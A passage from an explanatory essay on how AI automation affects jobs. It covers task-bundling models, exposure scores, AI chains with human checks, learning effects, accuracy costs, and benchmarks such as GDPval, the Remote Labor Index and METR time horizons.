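In the same example, a worker's pay can rise and then fall as machines improve. If output sells for $100 a unit, a worker assisted by two machines of quality 0.8 produces $256 worth instead of $100, so the employer can afford a large raise. But if a rival can run the whole job on machines and charge $49 a unit, the employer can pay the worker at most about $115 without being undercut. When machine quality reaches 0.9, that maximum falls to about $89, less than the original wage. Gans and Goldfarb's result that partial automation can raise labor income therefore depends on full automation remaining too low in quality or too expensive to compete.

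### Why firms automate tasks in bundles

A firm in this example that considered one task at a time would never reach the cheapest arrangement. With machine quality at 0.9 and two tasks already automated, automating a third raises the cost per unit from $34 to $39, but automating the third and fourth together lowers it to $30. So even if machine quality improves smoothly from 0.8 to 0.9, the firm goes directly from two automated tasks to four. Gans and Goldfarb conclude more generally that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may have to adopt machines for several tasks at once.

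A firm's gains from automation can also come late because people learn from their work. According to *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. An editor who stops reading submissions, for example, may become a worse judge of which to publish. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related ones adds little or nothing to output, since workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because workers no longer need the practice.

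A firm may therefore see disappointing results from its first AI tools even if replacing the whole workflow would be profitable. When firms automate several tasks together, the number of tasks people still do can also be a misleading sign of how close a job is to full replacement.

### What exposure scores miss

Many forecasts start from an exposure score, which is roughly the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known scores come from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. They estimated that about 19% of US workers could see at least half of their tasks affected.

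Averaging task scores assumes that automating one task leaves the others unchanged. Gans and Goldfarb argue that averaging overstates displacement if tasks are complements, as in the earlier example of the "80% exposed" job. An average can also understate displacement. In the cost example, a job with two of its four tasks automated would score only 50%, yet a small improvement in machine quality is enough to eliminate the job.

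*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it matters how exposure to AI is spread across a job's tasks. The paper uses résumés to identify the AI applications firms were building between 2010 and 2023, and language models to match those applications to the tasks of each occupation. To separate the effect of AI from the effects of firms' reasons for adopting it, the paper compares firms that usually hire from universities producing many AI graduates with firms that hire elsewhere.

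An increase of one standard deviation in a job's average exposure to AI reduced its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. But an increase of one standard deviation in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5%. We would expect this if workers move their time to the tasks that AI doesn't do. The evidence for this focus effect is indirect, because the data show how many people firms employed, not how well they did their remaining work. Most of the data also predate generative AI, which can do a much wider range of tasks.

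Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) illustrate the two extremes with telephone operators, who lost their jobs when automatic switching took over almost all their work, and economists, who got more time for research from a tool that files their expense reports.

A newer index, from *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), tries to account for bottlenecks within each task. A language model breaks the task into subtasks and rates the whole task by its bottleneck, which the paper defines as the subtasks that take most of the worker's time. This is a sensible way to predict how much time AI could save, but it is less useful for predicting replacement, because the weakest link may take very little time. A pharmacist's check for dangerous drug interactions might take a minute, but a pharmacy can't safely operate without it.

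### Jobs with few tasks

To take over the last of a job's n tasks, a machine in the model needs n times the quality the worker originally achieved. For a job with one task, the machine only has to match the worker. The economist Alex Imas, who co-wrote *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, therefore worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, although consultants usually have higher exposure scores. A long-haul driver's main task is driving safely, and other people often handle loading and logistics. A consultant does research, analyzes data, prepares presentations, reassures clients and coordinates a team.

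Firms also have a stronger incentive to automate a job when few tasks remain. Say 200 people do the same job at a cost of $100,000 each, and automating one more task would cost $10 million. If it is the last task, the firm saves $20 million a year in wages and recovers its investment in six months. If it is one of 20 equally long tasks, automating it frees only about $1 million worth of labor a year, so the investment takes ten years to pay off unless the workers use the freed time unusually well. A reader of the essay commented that this could make displacement abrupt, since it may not be worth investing in the last task until others have automated everything else.

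As with Kremer's waiter, the number of tasks depends on how one describes the job. Whether a machine replaces the worker depends on which parts of the job it can't do and whether the firm can give those parts to someone else. An autonomous truck that needs a person on board to handle breakdowns hasn't replaced the driver. If a repair crew can handle them instead, the truck has replaced the driver, even though a person still does that task.

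### Amodei's last 10%

The focus effect entered the public debate in May 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". He said this remaining part expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei credited the argument to Imas and to Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo.

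In the O-ring model, the gain from automating part of a job depends heavily on how well the machines do their tasks. Suppose a job has ten equal tasks and machines take over nine of them, so the person can spend ten times as long on the last one. If the machines match the person's original quality on each task, output rises tenfold. If they reach 95% of that quality, output rises by a factor of 6.3. At 80% it rises by only a third, and below about 77% the firm would have been better off without any automation.

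In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers it plausible that automating part of a job can make the remaining worker more valuable under certain conditions. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents may give clients better advice, and lower prices may bring in more clients. But automation may also leave less legal work to do, and so reduce the need for lawyers. For Gans, which outcome is more likely depends on, among other things, whether the freed attention improves the remaining work, what expertise that work requires, whether the firm will redesign the job, and how strongly demand responds to price.

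Demand is what turns higher productivity into more jobs or fewer. Its elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose each worker produces g times as much as before and the price falls in proportion. Sales then grow by a factor of g^ε, but each unit needs only 1/g as much labor, so the number of workers changes by a factor of

g^(ε−1)

For Amodei's tenfold gain, employment falls by 68% if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and more than triples if it is 1.5. If the price falls to a tenth, people won't have ten times as many tax returns prepared, but companies might well commission ten times as much custom software.

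Demand is usually more elastic for one firm than for its whole industry, because a firm that cuts its price can take customers from others. The first firms to automate may therefore hire while the industry as a whole sheds workers. Consistent with this, Hampole and colleagues found that employment in jobs highly exposed to AI fell relative to other jobs within the same firm, but firms that adopted AI grew faster, which offset much of the loss.

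Amodei doubted that the adjustment would be smooth, because AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did, and in June he again warned of lasting job losses. So far the labor market shows little sign of them. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by Anthropic's Peter McCrory, who found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. He also found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database in which Claude handles every task. However, hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has weakened. The data fit the view that AI still leaves bottleneck tasks in every occupation, but they don't show how long that will remain true.

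### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model's most generous assumption is that attention has no diminishing returns, so doubling the time spent on a task always doubles its quality. If quality grew only with the square root of time, doubling the hours would raise it by 41%. The best output in the four-task example would then be 1.28 instead of 2.56, and the bar for the last task would fall from 4 to 2. If quality couldn't exceed its original level of 1, extra attention would achieve nothing and the bar would fall to 1. The worker could still use the freed time to serve more customers, but a machine would no longer have to match a person who does the task exceptionally well.

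Extra attention probably improves results a lot in negotiation, research and difficult diagnoses, but only a little in payroll or data entry. The focus effect should therefore delay full replacement most in work where quality has no natural limit.

The model also treats all tasks as alike, but Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2026) that the effect of automation depends on whether the tasks it removes require more or less expertise than those that remain. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is mostly solving problems and handling exceptions. Fewer people are qualified to do it, so wages can rise even as employment falls. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson give inventory clerks as the opposite case. Computers took over the more expert part of the clerks' work, which made the job easier to enter but less well paid.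 A worker who keeps the last 10% of a job will therefore be more valuable only if that 10% is hard to do.

Workers may not spend the time that automation frees on the tasks where extra attention would be valuable. A programmer who no longer has to write documentation might keep polishing a favorite tool instead of talking to users. Gans's *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* models a firm that can pay for a minimum amount of time on each task but can't stop workers from adding time to the tasks they enjoy. The firm therefore has a reason to automate an enjoyable task, so that workers don't put too much of their effort into it.

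Finally, the model keeps the boundaries of the job fixed, although firms can redraw them. If AI starts to read a radiologist's images, a hospital could combine consulting with physicians and overseeing the AI in one broad job, or give each task to a specialist. Demirer and colleagues find that AI can favor either choice. It makes broad jobs cheaper by reducing the skill and time that tasks require, but it can also make narrow jobs more attractive by reducing the work of coordinating them. Studies that hold job boundaries fixed can therefore err in either direction, as *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows. For example, they may attribute a wage gain to AI exposure when it actually comes from specialization.

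There is some evidence that these boundaries are already moving. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) examines job postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Postings that involved AI combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI, and their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. The researchers, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, present the findings as descriptive. Larger projects may be more likely to involve AI, and a client who asks for an unusual combination of skills may not find anyone who has them.

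Redrawing jobs can prolong the need for people by giving them work that suits their strengths, but it can also end that need sooner. If twenty jobs each include one hour a week of work that only a person can do, a firm may need only one person to do all twenty hours. Chin and colleagues summarize work by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu that distinguishes between weak bundles of tasks, where a firm can easily remove a task, and strong bundles, which it does better to keep together. The focus effect protects workers best when their tasks form a strong bundle.

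### Incentives within a team

A firm's choice of whom to replace also depends on how it motivates the people who stay. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work in sequence and can see whether the person before them made an effort. If one person shirks, the next does too, and the project is likely to fail. This threat keeps people working for lower bonuses than they would otherwise demand. An AI system does its task whether or not the previous person made an effort, so adding one weakens the threat.

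When a firm has three workers and AI that is as good and as expensive as a person, it does best to replace the first or last worker some of the time, but never the middle one, who passes information along the chain. It may even leave some of its AI capacity unused. These results apply to teams that mix people and AI, because a team of only AI systems that always make an effort would have no shirking to prevent.

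## Why might the last steps be automated all at once?

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating a job's last two remaining tasks together can save money even when automating just one of them would raise costs. The tasks in that model have no order, but Demirer and colleagues put them in sequence and count the time people spend checking AI's work. If AI does several steps in a row, people check its work once instead of several times. A person doing a step in the middle interrupts the run, so automating that step can save a check as well as the work itself.

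### How an AI chain works

In this model, a product requires a fixed sequence of steps, and the firm can complete each step in one of three ways. A person can do it by hand. AI can do it and a person can check the result, which is augmentation. Or AI can do it as part of a chain of neighboring steps, where each result goes straight into the next step and a person checks only the final result. Every step in the chain except the last counts as automated. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, then AI finds the data, analyzes them and drafts a report. The data scientist checks only the report before presenting the findings.

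If the check finds a fault, the AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. The person's expected time on a chain of k steps is

time = c / (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k)

where c is the time it takes to instruct the AI and check its result once, and each q is the AI's chance of success at one step. The denominator is the same kind of product as in Kremer's formula. The AI's own working time costs nothing in the model, as under a flat subscription.

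Suppose a job has four steps that each take a person an hour, and each check takes half an hour. AI succeeds 95% of the time at the first, third and fourth steps but only 30% of the time at the second. Taken alone, the second step is faster for the person to do, since checking AI attempts until one succeeds would take an average of 1.67 hours.

| Arrangement | Person's expected time |
|---|---|
| A person does all four steps | 4.00 hours |
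| A person does step 2, AI does the others with a check after each | 2.58 hours |
| A person does step 2, AI does step 1 and a chain of steps 3 and 4 | 2.08 hours |
| AI does all four steps in one chain | 1.94 hours |

The single chain takes the least time, even though it succeeds only 26% of the time and needs about four attempts on average. It eliminates the hour of manual work and one of the two checks, which saves more time than the extra attempts add. A firm that tested AI on step 2 alone would miss this, because the person would do much better in that test.

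The difference is larger in the paper's three-step example, where a chain reduces the total time from 35.4 units to 15.6. A person working alone beats AI at two of the three steps. But AI rarely fails at one of those two, and checking its work there takes as long as doing the step by hand, so including that step in a chain saves the firm a long and mostly unnecessary check.

### Why a small improvement can change who does the work

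In the four-step example, AI can improve a great deal at step 2 before anything changes.

| AI's success rate at step 2 | Cheapest arrangement | Person's expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A person does step 2 | 2.08 hours |
| 20% | A person does step 2 | 2.08 hours |
| 30% | One chain | 1.94 hours |
| 50% | One chain | 1.17 hours |
| 95% | One chain | 0.61 hours |

The switch comes at about 28%. Below that, better AI at step 2 saves no time. Above it, the person no longer does any of the steps, and each further improvement saves time. Who does the work and how much the firm gains from better AI both change suddenly at the switch, but total time doesn't, because the two arrangements take equally long there.

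Demirer and colleagues show the same pattern when AI improves at everything at once. In their two-step example, the work takes 14 units of time by hand. As a measure of AI quality rises from 0.50 to 0.92, the firm uses AI only for the easier step, and the time falls to about 10.3 units. At 0.92 the firm switches to a single chain covering both steps, and the rate at which better AI saves time rises nearly thirtyfold. When quality reaches 1, the work takes 4 units. They link this to the productivity J-curve, in which the gains from some new technologies start slowly and surge later.

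Passing work between people makes the switch happen earlier. If step 2 needs a specialist, someone has to explain the work to the specialist, who then explains the result to the next person. If each hand-off takes 15 minutes, the arrangement with a person on step 2 takes 2.58 hours instead of 2.08, and AI takes over once it succeeds about 23% of the time.

A whole industry would change more gradually than any one firm in it, because firms differ in how well they can use the same AI and so reach their switching points at different times. Demirer and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, an economy of such firms behaves as if it had an elasticity of substitution between zero and one, even though no firm can substitute one step for another.

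All of this depends heavily on the final check. In the basic model, checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. If each extra step added just one minute to every check, the person in the example would keep step 2. The check also has to catch every fault, but a report based on the wrong data can look sound.

The model also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If AI fails because it doesn't know what a client said on the phone, it will fail every time, and repeating the chain only wastes the checker's time. A 30% success rate therefore justifies using a chain only if the failures are mostly random.

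### Scattered steps

Because a chain has to be unbroken, the gain from AI depends on where the suitable steps are as well as how many there are. In the paper's example, two steps are easy and two are hard. AI succeeds 70% of the time on an easy step and 30% on a hard one. An easy step takes 8 units of time to do by hand and 6 to check, while a hard one takes 6 and 3.5, respectively.

If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the job takes 28 units. If the two easy steps come first, AI can do both in a chain with one check. Those two steps then take 12.2 units instead of 16, so the whole job takes 24.2. Reordering the same steps raises AI's share of them from none to half. An exposure score only counts suitable steps, so it would be the same for both jobs.

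To measure this, Demirer and colleagues propose a fragmentation index, the expected time taken by a simple plan made by someone who could foresee which steps AI would get right at the first attempt. The index counts each check as one unit of time. If every step takes a person at least that long by hand, the order of the steps affects the index only through the products of AI's success rates for each pair of neighboring steps, added together. A higher sum means less fragmentation. With the success rates in the example, the sum is 0.63 for the alternating order and 0.79 when the easy steps come first. The index is a rough guide, since it can be from a quarter of the true minimum time to 1.25 times that minimum.

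### Do people already use AI in runs?

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which ones people use it for, and in what order the steps come. They used Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores for the first and Anthropic's records of Claude use for the second. Both cover the roughly 18,000 tasks in the US Labor Department's database of occupations. By these measures, AI could help substantially with 44% of the tasks, and people used it for 13%.

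The database doesn't give the order of the tasks, so the researchers prompted a language model, GPT-5-mini, for the most reasonable sequence in each occupation. They also took 13,482 steps from the American Productivity & Quality Center's catalog of business processes, such as procurement. Working groups of practitioners list the steps in this catalog in the order people perform them.

People tend to use AI for several steps in a row. The average run in the occupations is 1.45 steps, longer than if the same tasks were randomly reordered. In the practitioners' catalog it is 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 after random reordering. Long runs were very unlikely there because only 4% of the steps are marked as using AI. The researchers had to infer AI use from similar tasks in the occupations database, and only 15% of the steps had a close match.

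People are also more likely to use AI for a task if they use it for the task just before or just after. When similar tasks appear in several occupations, the difference is about 11 percentage points in each case. Comparing only related occupations, or only tasks of the same type, reduces it to between 4 and 6 points, which is still sizable next to the average rate of AI use, 13%. After these adjustments, using AI for a task two places away makes no clear difference.

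Evidence is mixed on whether people use AI less when the steps suited to it are more scattered. In the practitioners' catalog, with the share of suitable steps held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in how scattered they are goes with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps for which people use AI. The size of this estimate varies widely with how closely the researchers require the catalog to match the occupations database. They found no clear effect in the occupations themselves.

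That could be because GPT-5-mini's sequences are too inaccurate. The researchers had it reorder the shuffled steps of 345 processes from the catalog. It put 70% of neighboring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and recovered the full order in 24% of cases. It averaged 0.53 on Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones. Some lists, such as the options for a business deal, have no true order, so some of the disagreement isn't error.

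GPT-5-mini did about as well on records of eight real processes, getting the direction right for 68% of neighboring pairs. But its accuracy on pairs with a clear order ranged from 96% for traffic fines to 49% for domestic travel expenses. In the travel expense records, it treated "Request Payment" as the employee's first step, but the finance system makes that request near the end.

Random errors in the task order would tend to hide an effect of neighboring tasks. However, a language model could create a false effect by placing tasks on similar topics side by side, because AI is often good or bad at a whole topic. The practitioners' catalog rules out this explanation for the runs but has too few comparable steps to repeat the test of neighboring tasks.

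The data also can't show whether people skip the checks within a run. They show that people use Claude for neighboring steps, but that would be equally true if people checked every result. When the researchers count only the tasks that people mostly delegate outright, the effect of neighboring tasks is smaller and often not statistically significant. All of these results are associations. Runs average less than two steps, so the sudden changes the model predicts would still be in the future.

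### When half the job teaches the other half

*Workflows and Automation*, by the economist Philip Trammell, gives another reason to expect a late jump, one that doesn't depend on checks. Workers learn from doing related tasks, so a worker who hands over one task may get worse at the next, which is the opposite of the focus effect.

Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* quotes Trammell's example of a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. Suppose the work takes eight hours and AI takes over the writing. If the programmer debugs AI-written code as fast as their own, the work now takes four hours. If they are only three quarters as productive at debugging AI-written code, the work takes 5.3 hours. If they are half as productive, it takes eight hours and AI has saved no time. If they are even slower, they would do better to keep writing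 the code themselves.

If AI then learns to debug as well, the remaining time disappears all at once. If automating the first half of the job saved no time, automating the second half saves eight hours. Tyler Cowen, who writes for the blog, thinks effects like this will make AI's impact on growth much slower than the power of the models suggests, but that the phrase "and then all at once" still applies.

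Trammell extends the argument from tasks to jobs. If AI systems learn from their own and each other's experience, automating two jobs will have more than twice the effect of automating one. One person can rarely be both a company's engineer and its salesperson, but AI could do both jobs and use what it learns from customers to improve the product. But simulations by Farboodi and colleagues suggest that when tasks are complements, stronger data sharing between them gives automation only a one-time boost, after which it continues as slowly as before.

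Trammell cites an experiment as evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

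According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant.

Results varied widely with how people used the AI. The four who delegated everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven people who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. Another four, who relied on the assistant to find and fix errors, were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest score, 24%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so the differences may partly reflect who they were.

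The experiment supports the first part of Trammell's argument, that people learn less about code they didn't write. It doesn't measure how much longer they take to debug that code. If debugging speed fell in proportion to the quiz scores, by about a quarter, AI would save the programmer in the example a third of the day instead of half. The participants were also new to the library. A programmer who already knows it would miss out on less learning by delegating, at least at first.

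In the longer run, this effect could weaken human-plus-AI teams. If beginners who delegate never learn to find faults, firms will have fewer people who can check an AI chain properly. The best team would have to set aside time for people to practice, which would add to its costs and lower the standard AI alone has to meet.

### The cost of the last few errors

The strongest case against a sudden finish comes from Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run. AI systems improve as developers add data, computing power and model size, but each addition helps less than the one before. Near-perfect accuracy may therefore be extremely expensive even when good accuracy is cheap.

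In their model a firm chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for. The cost of a task is

cost = L × (1 − δ × r(a)) + κ(a)

where L is what the task costs when people do all of it, δ is the part of it that AI could do at all, r(a) is the fraction of that part which a system of accuracy a takes over, and κ(a) is the cost of the system. People's time falls in proportion to the uncertainty that the AI removes. A system that reads X-rays, for instance, might narrow many possible findings down to a few and leave the radiologist to choose among them. The firm stops paying for accuracy when the next improvement costs more than the labor it saves.

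Suppose people do a task for $100,000 a year, and AI could in principle do all of it. A system that does half the work costs $2,000 a year, and each further step toward full automation costs four times as much as the last.

| Work left to people | Cost of the AI system | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 10 share the system | Total per firm if 100 share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
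| One half | $2,000 | $52,000 | $50,200 | $50,020 |
| One quarter | $8,000 | $33,000 | $25,800 | $25,080 |
| One eighth | $32,000 | $44,500 | $15,700 | $12,820 |
| One sixteenth | $128,000 | $134,250 | $19,050 | $7,530 |
| None | $512,000 | $512,000 | $51,200 | $5,120 |

A firm that pays for its own system does best to leave a quarter of the work to people. If ten firms share the system, each should leave an eighth, and if a hundred share it, full automation is cheapest. A hundredfold fall in the price of AI would have the same effect as sharing the system among a hundred firms.

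Li and colleagues estimated these costs for computer vision, using 420 tasks in 263 US occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurate the work has to be. If each firm builds its own system, it is worth automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings come from partial automation. If one system serves every firm with the same task, that share rises substantially, and firms that adopt AI typically automate most of the task and leave a small part to people.

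The case where all firms share the cost is more relevant to general-purpose AI, because a developer can spread the cost of one model over millions of users. But each firm may still have to pay for accuracy on work specific to it, such as reading its own contracts or inspecting its own parts.

The claim that partial automation will last also depends on prices. The model holds the cost of computing and data fixed, so it shows which arrangement is cheapest at given prices. If those prices keep falling, full automation can become the cheapest. The model also leaves out any benefit from AI that is more accurate than people. Li and colleagues defend this omission by arguing that a system as good as a person will almost always become affordable before a better one does.

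Li and colleagues count only the time people spend on the remaining human work, while the chain model of Demirer and colleagues adds the checks and hand-offs needed when a person works in the middle of a process. If those extra costs are high, a firm may prefer to automate the last sixteenth of the work even when accuracy is expensive.

### Which outcome is likely where?

The switch to a full chain happens earlier when checks are fast. In the four-step example, if a check takes half an hour, AI takes over the weak step once it succeeds 28% of the time. If a check takes six minutes, a success rate of about 10% is enough. Software is often close to the six-minute case because programmers can run automatic tests. By contrast, a hiring mistake may take months to appear, and the employer can't simply run the process again.

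A long plateau followed by a sudden change is most likely when one weak step lies between several that AI already does well, or when people have to do the early steps to do the later ones well. Output then changes little as AI improves, until AI reaches the threshold for the weak step. If the weak steps are scattered and each has its own threshold, AI will probably take them over one at a time.

Partial automation is most likely to last when firms can separate hard cases from easy ones. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that the best policy is to let AI decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people. A person who takes over a whole case doesn't interrupt a chain of automated steps, so removing that person doesn't reduce the number of checks. This policy works only if the AI can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Firms also have more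 reason to keep people when the work requires high accuracy, or when the market is small and few firms can share the cost of a system.

Even the longest chain in Demirer and colleagues' model ends with a person checking the result, so full replacement also requires dropping or automating that check. Suppose the checker in the four-step example costs $100 an hour and AI succeeds at each step 99% of the time. Checking, including repeat attempts, costs about $52 per job and prevents a failure in 3.9% of jobs. Dropping the check saves money if a failure costs less than about $1,300. At a 99.9% success rate per step, that threshold rises to about $12,600. A translation agency might drop the check at that point, but a firm that designs bridges would not. A second AI system could do the checking instead, but if it shares the first one's flaws, it will miss the same errors.

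## Which skills does AI still lack, and how fast are they improving?

In late 2026, AI was still unreliable at telling good work from bad, so a second AI system could not reliably replace the person who makes the final check. AI was also weak at finishing long projects without error, working from vague instructions, learning on the job, dealing with people and doing physical work. Any of these could be the weakest link that keeps people necessary.

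### The jagged frontier

Researchers call the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly the jagged frontier. The term comes from a 2023 experiment, since published in Organization Science as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants had to invent a product and plan its launch in 18 small steps. Others had to solve a business case by combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, and the researchers had designed this case so that the AI would get it wrong.

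According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the product steps and worked 25.1% faster, and their work was 40% higher in quality. On the business case, 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two AI groups.

The researchers chose the case to trip up GPT-4, so a loss of 19 percentage points isn't typical. GPT-4 is also several generations old now. The consultants could have ignored the AI and done as well as those working without it, so many of them evidently trusted it where they shouldn't have. The more lasting lesson is that a human-plus-AI team can do worse than people alone when nobody knows where the AI's weak spots are.

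### Professional tasks and complete projects

Two newer tests compare AI with professionals and give very different results. GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic office work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare each AI result with a professional's. The best model at launch in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 47% of comparisons, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025). The testing company Artificial Analysis now runs its own version, led by Claude Opus 5.5, but it ranks models against one another, so it doesn't show how far ahead of people they are.

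The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 complete freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total. They include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web apps, and came from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in autumn 2025, the best AI met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1% according to The Decoder.

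The launch scores of 47% and 2.5% date from about the same time, so progress in AI can't explain the gap. Windfall Trust attributes it largely to the instructions. GDPval's instructions are detailed and come with the necessary files, while freelance clients often leave things out. The kind of work matters too, because GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many freelance projects require skilled use of programs for 3D modeling, video or audio.

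A complete project also has more ways to fail. Suppose a project has ten parts and a client rejects it if any of them is bad. An AI that does each part acceptably 69% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects, and one that does so 83% of the time would complete about 16%. A moderate improvement on parts would therefore let AI complete about six times as many projects. This can't be the whole explanation, because AI does no worse on the projects that took professionals longest, which presumably have more parts.

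AI alone could cost more per acceptable project than freelancers do. The projects are worth $600 on average, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each. If every attempt used the full budget and 15.8% succeeded, each acceptable project would cost about $950, not including the cost of checking which ones were acceptable. At $150 per attempt, AI alone would need to succeed on a quarter of the projects to match the freelancers' price.

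Even the freelance projects are simpler than running a business, because someone has already found the client, agreed on the job and collected the files. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that tasks in both tests are so self-contained that high scores wouldn't imply full automation of a profession.

### METR's time horizon

To measure how long a task AI can complete, METR pays experienced programmers and engineers to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve showing how each agent's success rate changes with the human time, and the agent's time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. A 16-hour horizon means that the AI is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert 16 hours. The AI often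 works several times faster than the expert. The human times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* represent someone new to the project, like a contractor in the first week, not an employee who already knows the code.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised to 3 hours and 34 minutes after changing the set of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the test had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

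In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to a report by The Information, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (relayed in Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

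METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

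Real work also seems to be much harder for AI than METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The best models were projected to succeed at 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time on September 1, 2026. The companies' data imply that models succeed that often at tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap narrows when Naam compares the same models, but the projections are still 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

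Part of this gap may come from impossible requests. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no AI could succeed 80% of the time, however short the tasks. But with a gap of more than thirtyfold, it is unsafe to assume that an AI with a 40-hour horizon can do a week of an employee's work.

### From half the time to almost always

Few firms would hand over work that fails half the time. To see what a horizon implies for more reliable work, suppose that AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, measured in human time. If H is the horizon at 50%, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

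P(t) = 2^(−t/H)

and the longest task AI can do with success rate p is

t = H × log₂(1/p)

When H is 16 hours, tasks must be no longer than about 5 hours for an 80% success rate and no longer than 14 minutes for a 99% success rate.

METR's own curve has a different shape. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as H × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where H is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's original horizons as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which puts β at about 0.8. The last column of the table applies that steepness to a 16-hour horizon.

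| Required success rate | Constant failure rate, H = 16 hours | Constant failure rate, H = 40 hours | METR's curve with GPT-5's steepness, H = 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 40 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 12.9 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 6.1 hours | 1.1 hours |
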